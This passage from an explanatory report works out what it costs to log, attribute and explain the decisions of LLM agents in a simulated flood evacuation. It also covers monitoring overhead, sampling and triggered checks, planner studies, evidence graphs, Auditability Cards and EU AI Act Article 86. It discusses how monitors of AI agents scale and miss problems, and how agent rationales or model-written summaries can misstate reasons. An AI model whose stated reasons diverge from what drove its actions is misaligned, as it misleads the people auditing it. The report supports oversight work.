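*E2SIM* (2026), which simulates everyday human behaviour, lists prices for GPT-5.6 Luna of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Requests above 272,000 tokens cost more, but the longest prompt in the evacuation has 15,000. At those prices, and counting input tokens alone, the evacuation simulation costs $76.50 and leave-one-out on every action costs about $2,576. Running each leave-one-out version 50 times would cost about $129,000.

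Answering the official's question about Resident 417 costs much less because it concerns one action. At step 12, leave-one-out processes 12² × 300 = 43,200 tokens, which costs less than a cent, or 43 cents with 50 runs per version. Most of the expense comes from auditing decisions that nobody has yet had a reason to question.

Extra reasoning also raises the cost. If the office asks every resident to write 100 more tokens of reasoning at each step, the additional 5 million tokens cost $6 to generate. If the reasoning stays in later prompts, the model processes it again at every later step, which adds 122.5 million input tokens and another $24.50. The office can avoid the $24.50 by logging the reasoning and leaving it out of later prompts, but the residents may then behave differently.

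Logging token counts lets an office estimate what each run costs. In *E2SIM*, several experiments shared one provider account, so the bill didn't show the cost of each run. The researchers estimated it from recorded token use, and the estimates were about 2% above the real bills.

### When agents hear one another

If each resident also receives everything that k other residents write, each step adds (1 + k)L tokens to a prompt. The simulation's total input tokens grow by a factor of 1 + k. The total for leave-one-out grows by a factor of (1 + k)², because there are more pieces to remove and each remaining prompt is longer.

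With five neighbours, the simulation processes about 2.3 billion tokens, and leave-one-out processes about 464 billion. The auditor can reduce this to about 77 billion by removing everything from one step at once, but then can't tell which neighbour's message mattered. Storage needn't grow much, because the log can keep each message once and record who received it.

If all 1,000 residents hear one another, the simulation processes 382.5 billion tokens, and leave-one-out would process about 12.9 quadrillion. The first total grows with the square of the number of agents, and the second with the cube. The simulation would fail before it could be audited, because the prompt at step 50 would have 15 million tokens.

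Real residents hear from a limited number of people, however large their town is. If k stays fixed, costs grow in proportion to the number of agents. This is consistent with *CityReal* (2026), a city simulation whose costs grow roughly linearly with its population. In *AgentEconomist* (2026), which runs economic experiments, time and token use also grow roughly linearly with the number of households and repeated experiments. A workflow with five households and five experiments used about 500,000 tokens and took 20 minutes.

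Growth can be less regular when an event makes many agents respond at once. Mendoza and colleagues ran their fire simulation with one to five agents and found that token use rose sharply and became more variable as they added agents. With three or more agents, it jumped at steps 10 and 20, probably because several agents had to make new plans. The evacuation order at step 12 could have the same effect, so average token use per step would be a poor guide to the capacity the office needs.

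### Shorter prompts and cached prompts

Most designs don't put the full history in each prompt. Suppose retrieval limits Resident 417's prompt to ten pieces of 300 tokens. From step 10 onwards, neither the prompt nor the number of tokens needed to audit each action grows. Over the whole run, the simulation processes 136.5 million tokens and leave-one-out processes about 1.3 billion, just under 10 times as many. With this limit, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles both totals.

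Caching lowers the price without shortening the prompt. The provider saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. In *E2SIM*'s price list, cached input costs $0.02 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate, and new text costs 25% more when it is saved to the cache. The savings are large for agents because each prompt repeats most of the previous one. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested an agent that writes code for molecular simulations, and most of the agent's input was cached text.

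If every resident's history stays in the cache, the simulation's reading costs $11.10 instead of $76.50. Caching saves a smaller share of the cost of leave-one-out. When the auditor removes the third of twelve pieces, the first two match the cache, but the model has to reread the other nine at full price. On average, about half the text in the shortened prompts follows the gap. The cost of auditing every action therefore falls only from about $2,576 to $1,382, assuming the office doesn't pay to save prompts it will never reuse. The audit then costs about 125 times as much as the simulation's reading, up from 34 times without caching.

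Reruns of the whole simulation keep the full benefit of caching. The test described earlier for explaining a collective outcome runs four versions with 20 random seeds each, or 80 runs in total. The input for these runs costs $6,120 without caching and $888 with it.

Some software also stores the model's replies. *Ask WhAI* (2025), which simulates medical encounters and questions the agents about their beliefs, returns a stored reply whenever the prompt and history are identical. A run with 15 encounters needs about 180 to 200 exchanges with the model. Stored replies reduce the new model calls needed to repeat a run up to the point where the researcher changes something, although a different order of exchanges can prevent a match. They can't show how much a decision varies, because the same prompt and history always get the same reply. An auditor who wants 50 independent reruns has to switch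 the store off, which *Ask WhAI* allows.

### How long logging takes

The tool Aegis checks each call before it runs and then signs the record. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, with 95% of calls delayed by less than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by less than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to reply, so Resident 417 would hardly be slower. Fifty calls at the median delay would add about 0.4 seconds to the resident's whole run.

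Most of that delay probably comes from extracting the text from the call, sending it to the checking service and back, classifying it and applying the rules, rather than from writing the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured a system that records and hash-chains events without Aegis's checking service. It added a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which comes to 2.4 seconds and 25.6 megabytes for 50,000 events.

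The recorder can also publish a combined hash for every 100 events on a blockchain, a public record that no single organisation controls, to provide independent evidence of what was logged. At the reported price of $2.30 per 100,000 events, publishing the hashes for the evacuation would cost $1.15. But the system deliberately leaves out the model's chain of thought, because its form varies between providers, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. An office that wants the reasoning has to store it in addition to those 512 bytes.

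That text also takes up little space. At about four characters per token, the new text from the evacuation takes roughly 60 megabytes, and a full copy of every prompt takes 1.5 gigabytes. The office can store only the changes, rebuild a prompt when an auditor asks for it, and compare its hash with the one in the log. This works only if the office also keeps the version of the software that assembled the prompt. Adding a full copy every ten steps would bring the total to about 240 megabytes and give the auditor a nearby starting point from which to rebuild a prompt.

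Shah and Kathrotia's software writes an audit record when it condenses a history, merges memories or returns to an earlier state, because information can get lost or altered at those points. They measured the overhead on test runs with planted faults and haven't yet established what it would be on live systems.

### Does the overhead rise with the number of agents?

No published experiment seems to measure how auditing overhead changes with the number of agents when the task stays the same. Multiplying the delay for one call by the number of calls is a poor substitute, because agents that act at the same time may have to wait for the same logging software.

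Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder uses a single component to put simultaneous calls in order. If 1,000 residents finish a turn together and each entry takes 48 microseconds, the last resident waits 48 milliseconds. If a single copy of a slower service handled one call every 8.3 milliseconds, the last resident would wait 8.3 seconds. More copies would shorten the queue, but the office would then have to combine their records in the right order. Nian and colleagues tested consecutive calls, so their figures don't cover 1,000 calls arriving at once.

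System-level tracing records what a computer does without relying on the agent's own software. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) observes the operating system and the traffic between the agent and its model, then matches the model's replies with the program and file activity that follows. On three programming tasks, the overhead was 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. The paper also traces a team of six agents, which produced 3,153 events after the software combined related ones, but it gives no overhead for that case.

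Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent-Warden* that their tracer added 0.2% to 3.5% overhead when it followed 1,000 rapid cycles of starting programs and handling files. The lowest figure is uncertain because it varied by 1.2 percentage points between rounds. They too did not vary the number of agents.

Both tools are more useful for agents that run programs than for Resident 417. In Cui and colleagues' test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program later read it. Their tracer connected these events in all 30 runs of each set-up, while an ordinary application log did not. But the residents' messages travel inside the simulation software. A tool that tracks only programs and files may show 1,000 residents as one program, and it wouldn't record which neighbour persuaded whom.

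### Measured costs of attribution

Attribution takes seconds per action instead of milliseconds. A forward pass is one calculation from a prompt to a model's output. A backward pass works back through that calculation to find how sensitive the output is to each token, so one backward pass can score the whole prompt. On the benchmark A3Bench, Liu and colleagues compared four methods, each with the same three small stand-in models:

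| Method | Passes per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, which removes different combinations of inputs | 64 forward | 9.9–16.0 |
| Leave-one-out | about 41 forward | 9.6–12.9 |
| Revealing the inputs in order | about 41 forward | 6.1–7.1 |
| Liu and colleagues' gradient method | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.1–2.8 |

Revealing the inputs in order is faster than leave-one-out because most of the prompts are shorter, containing only the beginning of the history. The gradient method took less than a quarter as long as leave-one-out. This speedup is smaller than the reduction in passes, partly because a backward pass takes more computation than a forward one.

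At these speeds, scoring all 50,000 actions in the evacuation one at a time would take 29 to 39 hours with the gradient method and 5.5 to 9 days with leave-one-out or ContextCite. These are rough estimates because the histories differ in length. More processors would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

The ranking can also change with the length of the run. ContextCite used 64 passes for each question. If each pass keeps about half of the inputs, ContextCite reads about 32 times as many tokens as the simulation, however long the run is. Leave-one-out reads fewer tokens than ContextCite in runs of up to 47 steps and more in longer ones, including the evacuation. The gradient method needs three passes for a run of any length. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for all but short prompts, since 50 inputs have more than a quadrillion possible combinations.

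The gradient method is faster than leave-one-out and can also be more accurate. With two of the three stand-in models, it ranked the right source first much more often. With the third, Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out ranked the right source first more often (45.2% of cases against 37.8%), but the gradient method more often had it in the top five (83.8% against 67.9%). An auditor who reads several candidates could reasonably use the gradient method, but one who accepts only the top result should first test the chosen stand-in model. Both still need a few reruns to test the result.

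### What large simulations spend

Simulations far larger than the evacuation already exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes AgentSociety, a simulated city with over 10,000 agents, and OASIS, a social-media simulation that supports up to one million. OASIS reaches that size partly because some actions don't need a model call and not all agents are active at once.

*YuLan-OneSim* (2025) simulated the spread of culture among about 100,000 agents for three rounds, using 96 worker machines and one coordinator. A round took an average of 6,026 seconds (about 100 minutes) and produced more than 294,000 events. Basic records of those events, at 512 bytes each, would take up about 150 megabytes per round. If each event also needed an 8.3-millisecond check and the machines shared the work equally, each machine would spend about 25 seconds on checks, or 0.4% of the round.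 This estimate combines figures from two unrelated systems, but it suggests that basic logging would add little time or storage at that size.

Using a language model for fewer agents saves much more than any change to the log could. *GASim* (2026) simulated 10,000 agents over 30 steps, using a language model for only 100 of them and numerical rules for the rest. It used 61,771 tokens, compared with 316,944 for an earlier mixed design and 24.3 million when a model ran every agent. The last figure is only 2,430 tokens per agent, so these are probably totals for one step. The run took 0.67 hours, compared with 6.69 hours for the earlier mixed design.

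These budgets measure the work of running a simulation but don't show how much an audit would add. Token and event counts also don't show what the software recorded about each decision. *E2SIM* includes logging in its total running time, so readers can't tell how much time logging adds.

### Who reads the results?

Reading every resident's history once takes a model 15 million tokens and costs about $3. Asking it a separate question about each action, with the history up to that point, takes 382.5 million tokens. On A3Bench, large commercial models took 10.5 to 36.9 seconds per question when they read the whole history, while Liu and colleagues' full system of small models took 7.4 seconds on one processor. The comparison depends on the equipment and on how busy the commercial services were.

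People read logs much more slowly than machines do. One resident's 15,000 tokens are about 11,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would finish in 45 minutes. Reading the logs of all 1,000 residents would take 750 hours, or almost 19 working weeks, not counting time to think or check a source. A machine can process the same text for a few dollars, so auditors will likely run out of time long before they run out of storage or money.

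False alarms also take up reviewers' attention. If each of the 50,000 turns included one harmless call, Aegis's error rate of 1.2% would produce 600 false alarms, which would take a reviewer 20 hours to check at two minutes each. In the opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) compare this with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and miss important ones. They add that a company can't simply hire more people to sort alerts, because a reviewer needs to know the subject to decide whether an agent's judgment was defensible.

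### Sampling and triggers

The simplest economy is to audit a random sample. Leave-one-out on 1% of the evacuation's actions would read about 129 million tokens and cost about $26, which is roughly a third of the original run without caching. Whether 500 actions are enough depends on how common the problem is. If a fault affects a share p of all actions, a sample of n actions contains at least one example with probability

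1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The sample has a 99.3% chance of including at least one faulty action if 1% of actions are faulty, but only a 39% chance if 0.1% are. If only one of the 50,000 actions is faulty, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

The choice between sampling actions and sampling residents also affects reading time and the chance of catching a problem. To understand 500 actions scattered across the town, a person would have to read 500 separate histories, which would take about 190 hours. The complete runs of ten residents also contain 500 actions but take only seven and a half hours to read. But if a badly written persona affected every action of ten residents in the town, the scattered sample would include at least one of those actions 99.3% of the time, while a sample of ten residents would include an affected resident less than 10% of the time. A model could examine the scattered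 sample while people read the complete runs of a few residents.

It usually makes sense to keep the full log and analyse only a sample of it. The office can score another 500 actions next month, but it can't recover text that it never stored. Srikumar and Nguyen are more willing to record less. Using the example of a bank whose agents check new clients, they argue that keeping and processing every model call and reasoning step becomes impractical. They recommend detailed monitoring where mistakes are serious, such as compliance checks on loans, and less for an agent that summarises meetings. Their argument is weak for the evacuation, which adds only 60 megabytes of text, but much stronger for a bank with millions of sensitive conversations.

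Triggers limit expensive checks to cases that look unusual. If a cheap check costs c per action, an expensive one costs E, and the cheap check flags a share f of actions, the average cost per action is c + fE. Suppose the expensive check adds 23% to the cost of running a model, the cheap one adds 0.5%, and the cheap check flags 2% of the traffic. The total overhead is then 0.5% + 0.02 × 23%, or just under 1%. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut its overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a fuller one on the part that looked risky.

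A trigger misses problems that its designer didn't anticipate. The office should therefore also examine a random sample of unflagged actions to estimate how many problems the trigger misses. The office also needs a comparison group. If it examines only residents who stayed at home, it may find that 70% had a note about a false alarm and blame the note, even though the share might also be 70% among residents who left.

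### Savings that remove the evidence

Other ways to cut costs change the simulation itself and can leave an auditor with less to read. In *MobileCity* (2025), the software prepares a list of possible actions and the model returns only the number of its choice, so Resident 417 couldn't have chosen "wait for my sister" unless it was on the list. When two agents meet, they exchange selected memories instead of holding a conversation. The log can still show which options an agent had and what it chose, but it contains no reasoning for the choice.

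*PhysicsAgentABM* (2026) moves most of the reasoning from individuals to groups of agents. This reduced model calls from 8,250 to as few as 683 per step, and tokens from 2.3 million to 490,000. An auditor can read the reasoning behind a group's predicted behavior, but has less text about any one member. *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) proposes another mixed design, with layers of written rules, small language models and large ones. The office would need to log which layer produced each decision, or an auditor might look for a chain of thought behind a decision that came from a written rule.

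Precomputing agents' decisions reduces model use during a simulation the most. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. Each agent remembers its last three rounds. Before the simulation, the researchers prompted the model with every possible memory and stored the probability of each allowed word. During the simulation, an agent looks up its current memory and draws a word from those probabilities, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

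With two words, a round has four possible combinations of choices, so three rounds have only 4³ = 64. One table of that size works for any number of agents and steps. It also lets auditors run some checks with almost no extra computation. To test whether an earlier round mattered, they change it and look up the new probability, with no sampling error and no further calls to the model.

The table stores the model's choice but not its text. The loss is limited in this game because the ordinary prompt asks for the choice before the reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice. It is more serious for an agent that reasons before acting, because the table stores the choice the model would make immediately, which may differ from the one it would reach after reasoning.

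Resident 417's memories also don't fit into a small table. If the office reduced them to 20 yes-or-no facts, there would be more than a million combinations, and any detail outside those facts would no longer affect the decision. The office could test the table by running the full model for a random sample of residents and comparing the results. If the table gives a 30% chance of staying and the resident stays in 60 of 100 runs of the full model, the table no longer represents the resident the office set out to study.

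## What can a reader without technical training learn from these records?

An office should decide which records to pay to keep based on the questions people will ask. The official with the evacuation plan wants to know whether to change it because of a simulated result. A manager whose agent opened a school wants to know whether the agent broke a rule. If the office also uses an agent to rank rescue calls during a real flood, a caller who waits six hours for a boat will want to know why the agent put others ahead of her.

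| Reader's question | Records that help | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: should this result inform a plan? | Repeated runs of the whole simulation; a comparison with a real event | The range of outcomes and how far anyone has checked them |
| Manager: did the agent break a rule? | Log entries with the action, the approval and their times | "Yes", "no" or "the log can't settle it" |
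| Affected person: why did the decision go against me? | The facts in the prompt, the ranking criteria, reruns with one fact changed | Which facts counted, and what would have changed the result |

A chain of thought can suggest where to look in all three cases, but it can't settle any of them by itself.

The manager should insist that the summary count calls with no approval record separately. Suppose an agent made 40 calls that needed approval. The log shows that 31 were approved and two were refused, but the approval field is missing for the other seven. A summary that reads "two violations found" is true, but a manager would probably take it to mean that the other 38 calls were fine.

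### How planners came to trust a simulation

The design study by Li and colleagues, which produced the campus simulation of 13,000 agents, shows how officials judge such results. The researchers worked mainly with two senior directors, a social media director and two preparedness specialists. These planners watched recordings and compared scenarios, and mostly left the settings to the researchers. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in interviews, meeting transcripts and emails.

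The first prototype had 100 agents that read official announcements and discussed them online. The planners cared about misinformation but doubted that the simulation would help, because they had no way to check it against real discussion, much of which takes place in private channels. The planners redirected the project towards the annual graduation ceremony, where anyone can watch how the crowd moves.

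Mistakes in the next versions were useful because they prompted specialists to raise points that had not come up in the early interviews. When every agent walked at the same speed, one specialist asked about people with disabilities. When only students left the stadium, another pointed out that each graduate would probably have at least two relatives there. At the real ceremony in May 2025, more than half of those present were family or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats. The researchers rebuilt the simulation to include family and friends.

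An ordinary departure in the simulation then took about 20 minutes, as it does in reality, and one planner said this gave the team some baseline trust. The team then simulated emergencies. With an exit open in the northwest corner, 80% of the agents left in 23% less time, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. The university began reviewing whether the exit was feasible. The team also adopted proposals to train coordinators to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones, and to write separate procedures for different emergencies.

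A calm departure tests walking speeds and bottlenecks, so it gives some support to a result about an exit but very little to a claim about how people would react to a bomb threat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed the crowd under threat and didn't test whether the new procedures make anyone safer. They also found that in the early versions, which left out much of the setting, fluent, realistic-looking behaviour made the results look relevant to policy without showing their limits.

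### What planners inspected in WhatIf

*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) gave planners control of a simulation of 12,278 people at a graduation ceremony. A language model chooses each agent's destination and writes a reason for the choice, and a separate engine moves the agent. Users can add exits, police or threats, rewind the run, branch from an earlier moment and compare the results. They can also click on an agent to see its persona, its latest reason and its group's messages, and they can interview it.

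Five preparedness professionals from one university team tried the system. They had 3 to 18 years of experience, and only one had used simulation software before. Each spent 30 minutes on a guided tornado exercise and 45 minutes planning alone for an active shooter. Three of them then worked together for 40 minutes.

The most valuable discovery was that some agents who needed a ramp crossed the whole stadium to reach the only exit that had one, even with a shooter present. The team had never raised this problem in its discussion exercises. A planner can confirm it on a map of the stadium without trusting anything an agent wrote.

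Other observations are harder to check. During the shooting, agents gathered in orderly groups, which one participant considered unrealistic. She interviewed some of them and concluded that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. Li and colleagues treat this as the root cause. This is plausible because the agents do exchange messages within groups, but the model wrote the answers as explanations on request. Rerunning the scene without the group messages would be a better test. Another participant noticed that the agents' answers were very similar and doubted that 12,000 of them represented much diversity.

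Participants preferred individual cases to statistics and expected colleagues to find them more persuasive. One participant interviewed agents who had run towards the shooter and learned that they were looking for a friend. She wouldn't have done the same but could understand it. A case like this is easy to remember, but it doesn't show how many agents did the same. The official should ask for that number before changing a plan.

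The display could also mislead a careful reader, because the reason on the screen may be several rounds old. WhatIf calls the language model only when an agent's situation changes, and the engine keeps the agent moving in between. Showing when the model wrote each reason would help.

In the individual sessions, participants made 259 changes to the simulations but inspected agents only 32 times and held three interviews. One participant said she sometimes forgot the inspection tools were there. Usability scores averaged 70.7 out of 100 and ranged from 46.7 to 86.7. The group's joint run had the fewest deaths, but its members had already practised the scenario alone. The study had no comparison group, such as a team using only maps and discussion. The researchers didn't check participants' interpretations against reruns, so the number of misreadings is unknown.

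### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

One way to check whether readers understand a model is to ask them to predict its behaviour. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for this its simulatability. The official could read an explanation of why Resident 417 stayed, then look at ten altered versions of step 12 and guess in which ones the resident would leave. If the official guesses no better than someone who hasn't read the explanation, the official has learned little from it about the resident's behaviour.

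Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations in this way, with a language model in the reader's place. They took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about short passages from Wikipedia. Some of the questions have no answer in the passage. The test has four steps:

1. A small open-weight model answers the first question in a pair.
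2. A judge, GPT-5-mini, sees this answer and predicts how the model will answer the second question.
3. The judge predicts again, this time with an explanation of the first answer.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the model actually answered.

The gain from an explanation is

Δ = Score⁽²⁾ − Score⁽¹⁾

where Score⁽¹⁾ is the judge's accuracy without the explanation and Score⁽²⁾ its accuracy with it. If the judge gets 60 of 100 predictions right without the explanation and 75 with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. The table gives the range for three models, counting only exact matches.

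| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution result rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The model's reasoning helped the judge most, but only when the model wrote it before answering. An explanation written afterwards helped less than a plain statement of which sentence had mattered. Single words didn't help, probably because they lost their context. Rewriting the attribution result in fluent prose didn't make it more useful.

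Most of the benefit of reading the reasoning seems to come from information about the passage, which would help anyone answer the second question, rather than about the model. When the judge read Llama's reasoning, its predictions of Llama's answers improved by 24.0 points. The same reasoning improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters as much. In one of the paper's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which almost gives the judge the answer.

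A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, also gained most from the reasoning. But both judges are language models, and Hong and Roth do not settle how closely the judges' predictions match what people would learn. The questions also had short answers in a passage that the judge could read. Resident 417's choice depends on a persona, a memory store and chance, and no passage contains the right answer.

### Do explanations improve people's judgement?

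In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. People with no help were right about 59% of the time, compared with 74% for those given a model's explanation and 73% for those given passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The explanations were quicker to read, but when an explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only about 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

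Attribution displays may also fail to help readers tell when an AI is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested about 1,600 people on book and beer reviews and on law-school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the people. Its advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations, such as highlighted words, did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, including when it was wrong.

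Attribution sometimes helps. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked about 30 students to predict a model's outputs. LIME scores raised the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on data in tables but had no clear effect on text. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones had helped, so an office can't find out whether its explanations work by asking officials to rate them.

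More detail can make errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw how the model calculated its price were worse at correcting its large mistakes than those who saw only the result, apparently because the extra detail was too much to take in.

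All these experiments concern single answers. An agent's trajectory contains far more material, so information overload could be worse. But it also contains events that a reader can check, and the effect of sources in the 2025 experiment suggests that pointing readers to these events is worthwhile.

### Two answers to the official

Suppose the office has rerun step 12 and asks an analyst why Resident 417 stayed. The analyst could write:

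> Resident 417 stayed home out of concern for a sister who had promised to visit. Like many older people who live alone, the resident put family before personal safety. Offering transport to relatives would encourage people in this group to leave.

This is easy to read and gives the official something to do. But it takes the reason from the chain of thought as a fact, treats one simulated resident as evidence about older people in general and recommends a measure that nobody has tested. A more careful answer would be:

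> The log records that the order reached Resident 417 at step 12, that the prompt included a note about the sister's visit, and that the resident messaged her and got no reply (entry r417-s12). The model wrote that it would wait for her. We infer that the visit was not the main reason the resident stayed, because the resident stayed in 12 of 20 reruns with the note and 11 of 20 without it. When we removed the line about low trust in official alerts, the resident stayed in 3 of 20. We don't know how the model used that line, whether other residents stayed for the same reason, or whether real people in the town would behave like this. These results alone don't justify changing the plan.

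The second answer is longer and may satisfy the official less, but it lets the official disagree with one part without rejecting the rest. For example, its first paragraph is wrong if someone finds that the order arrived at step 13, and its second paragraph needs to change if another 100 reruns give a different result.

The answer works best as the top layer of a larger record. An official could stop after these paragraphs, or open the table of reruns behind the second one, and then the log entry and full prompt if something looks odd. Each layer should link to the exact entries below it, so that readers don't have to search 50,000 turns for the relevant one.

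### Linking claims to evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that builds these links for agents that write code or analyse data. It copies the session's record as the agent works and arranges it in three layers:

- Trace records hold the original messages, tool calls and results.
- Evidence nodes group related records, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
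- Workflow nodes group the evidence into phases such as planning, carrying out the work, checking it and stating a conclusion.

Labelled arrows connect the nodes. For example, "produces" connects an action to a file it created, "checked by" connects a result to a test, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim. In the evacuation, a reader could start from the claim "the order reached Resident 417" and follow a "supports" arrow back to the delivery record. The reader could also see if the only evidence for the claim "the resident stayed because of the sister" was the model's own sentence.

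Kim and colleagues tried this on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality measurements. Its first program failed because a required component wasn't installed, and the graph connected the failure to the repair, the successful second run and the final report. In the other, an agent added a function to a software library. The agent's final message reported one successful test run, but a reader couldn't tell from that message alone which test covered what. The graph showed that an earlier run had tested the main behaviour and that the agent had later added a safeguard with its own test.

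These examples show that the links can be built, but the researchers didn't test whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with them. Even a short session produces a graph with many nodes, and a civil-protection official would probably need someone to pick out the few relevant to a claim.

The Minimal Explanation Packet that Chaduvula and colleagues propose is simpler. It keeps three things together: an explanation, the evidence behind it and a signal of how reliable it is. For the agent that opened a school as a shelter, a packet might contain:

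| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent opened the school at step 14, relying on a permission result from step 9 |
| Evidence | The prompt at step 14, the register's reply at step 9 and the call to open_shelter |
| Reliability | The register's own records contain the same query; in 20 reruns without the permission result, the agent opened the school twice |

The reliability signal needs a plain description, because signals differ greatly in strength. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest repeating the run to see whether the result is consistent, or using flags from a model judge, but neither proves that the explanation is right. A green tick beside the explanation would hide these differences. The researchers used the packet to organise their own analysis and didn't test it with readers.

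### When a model writes the summary

Few offices have an analyst who can write a careful answer about every resident, so many will ask a language model to do it. The model can add its own errors to the agent's. Its summary may leave out an important entry, change "the resident wrote that" to "the resident wanted to", or cite an entry that doesn't support the claim.

LEDGER has this problem in its upper layers, where a language model decides which records belong together and which evidence supports which claim. Ordinary software first extracts those records from the trace by fixed rules. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and they call the resulting graph an aid to review rather than a source of truth. Their software keeps the original records and a log of how it built the graph, so a reader can check whether an apparent gap is a mistake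 by the agent or an error in the graph. They recommend that future displays separate what the software recorded from what the model inferred.

An official without technical training can check some of this by opening a random sample of the links in a summary and seeing whether each entry says what the summary claims. If ten sampled links are all correct, many others could still be wrong, because a sample of ten would contain no errors about 5% of the time even if 26% of the summary's links were wrong. With 60 correct links, the same reasoning lowers the 26% to about 5%.

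This check finds bad links but not missing evidence. Every link in the summary can be correct even if the summary never mentions the false alarm. Someone should also pick a few log entries at random and ask whether the summary should have included them. It also helps to label the summary with its author, its date and the model that wrote it, as with any reconstruction made after the event.

### Reports on the whole system

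A reader needs to know what the records can and can't establish before relying on any explanation. For this purpose, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a compact report on an agent system. The idea comes from model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's performance and limits.

A card for the evacuation, organised by their five dimensions of auditability, might look like this:

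| Question | Entry on the card |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The log contains every tool call with its arguments and result |
| In what context? | It includes retrieved memories but not failed attempts to deliver a message |
| Did it follow the rules? | The log can settle three of the office's four rules; it doesn't record approvals |
| Who was responsible? | It links each action to a resident and a persona, but not to the persona's author |
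| Can we trust the evidence? | A regulator receives the latest hash after every step |

A manager who read this before the run would still have time to add the missing approval field.

The card covers the evidence but not whether the simulation resembles the town. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) call for development and deployment reports that would cover this. The reports should state who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was enough. They should also say who ought to interpret the results, how to use them, and where earlier uses succeeded or failed. Developers would update the reports whenever somebody applied the simulation to a new problem.

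For the campus simulation, such a report could state that the researchers compared a simulated ordinary departure with a real one but made no such comparison for an emergency. Luo and colleagues also say that an organisation that commissions a simulation should let someone else control its validation, because it may prefer a certain result. They warn that once a provisional result enters the policy record, later models may use it as an established baseline.

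They want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure, not only comment at the end. Before the results inform a recommendation, these communities should receive them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture and a formal chance to contest the interpretation. The ramp in the WhatIf study supports asking early, because a wheelchair user who knew the stadium could probably have pointed out the problem without any simulation.

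Participation takes time, and an office preparing for next week's flood may not have it. The paper is a position statement and doesn't test whether the reports or consultations lead to better decisions. But most of the questions in the reports take little effort to answer, and an office learns something useful if it finds that it can't say how anyone validated its simulation.

### The right to an explanation in European law

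Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a legal right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, called the deployer, must provide the explanation, not the company that developed it.

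The right covers the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, including access to public benefits and the ranking of emergency calls, but not critical infrastructure. The caller who waited six hours for a boat could qualify. A resident of a town whose evacuation plan drew on a simulation probably couldn't, because the office made no individual decision about that person. EU or national law can restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

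Article 86 doesn't mention chains of thought, attribution scores or logs. The office could probably comply by telling the caller that the agent ranked calls by water depth, medical need and the number of people, that a dispatcher approved the list, and that the agent had recorded her as living on the second floor. Unlike a fluent paragraph about balancing many urgent needs, this explanation gives her facts to check, so she would know to contest the floor record if she lives on the ground floor.

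The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The article falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, which the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus left unchanged. But that law postponed both the high-risk duties and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, the classification rules now start on 2 December 2027. Until then, a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86.

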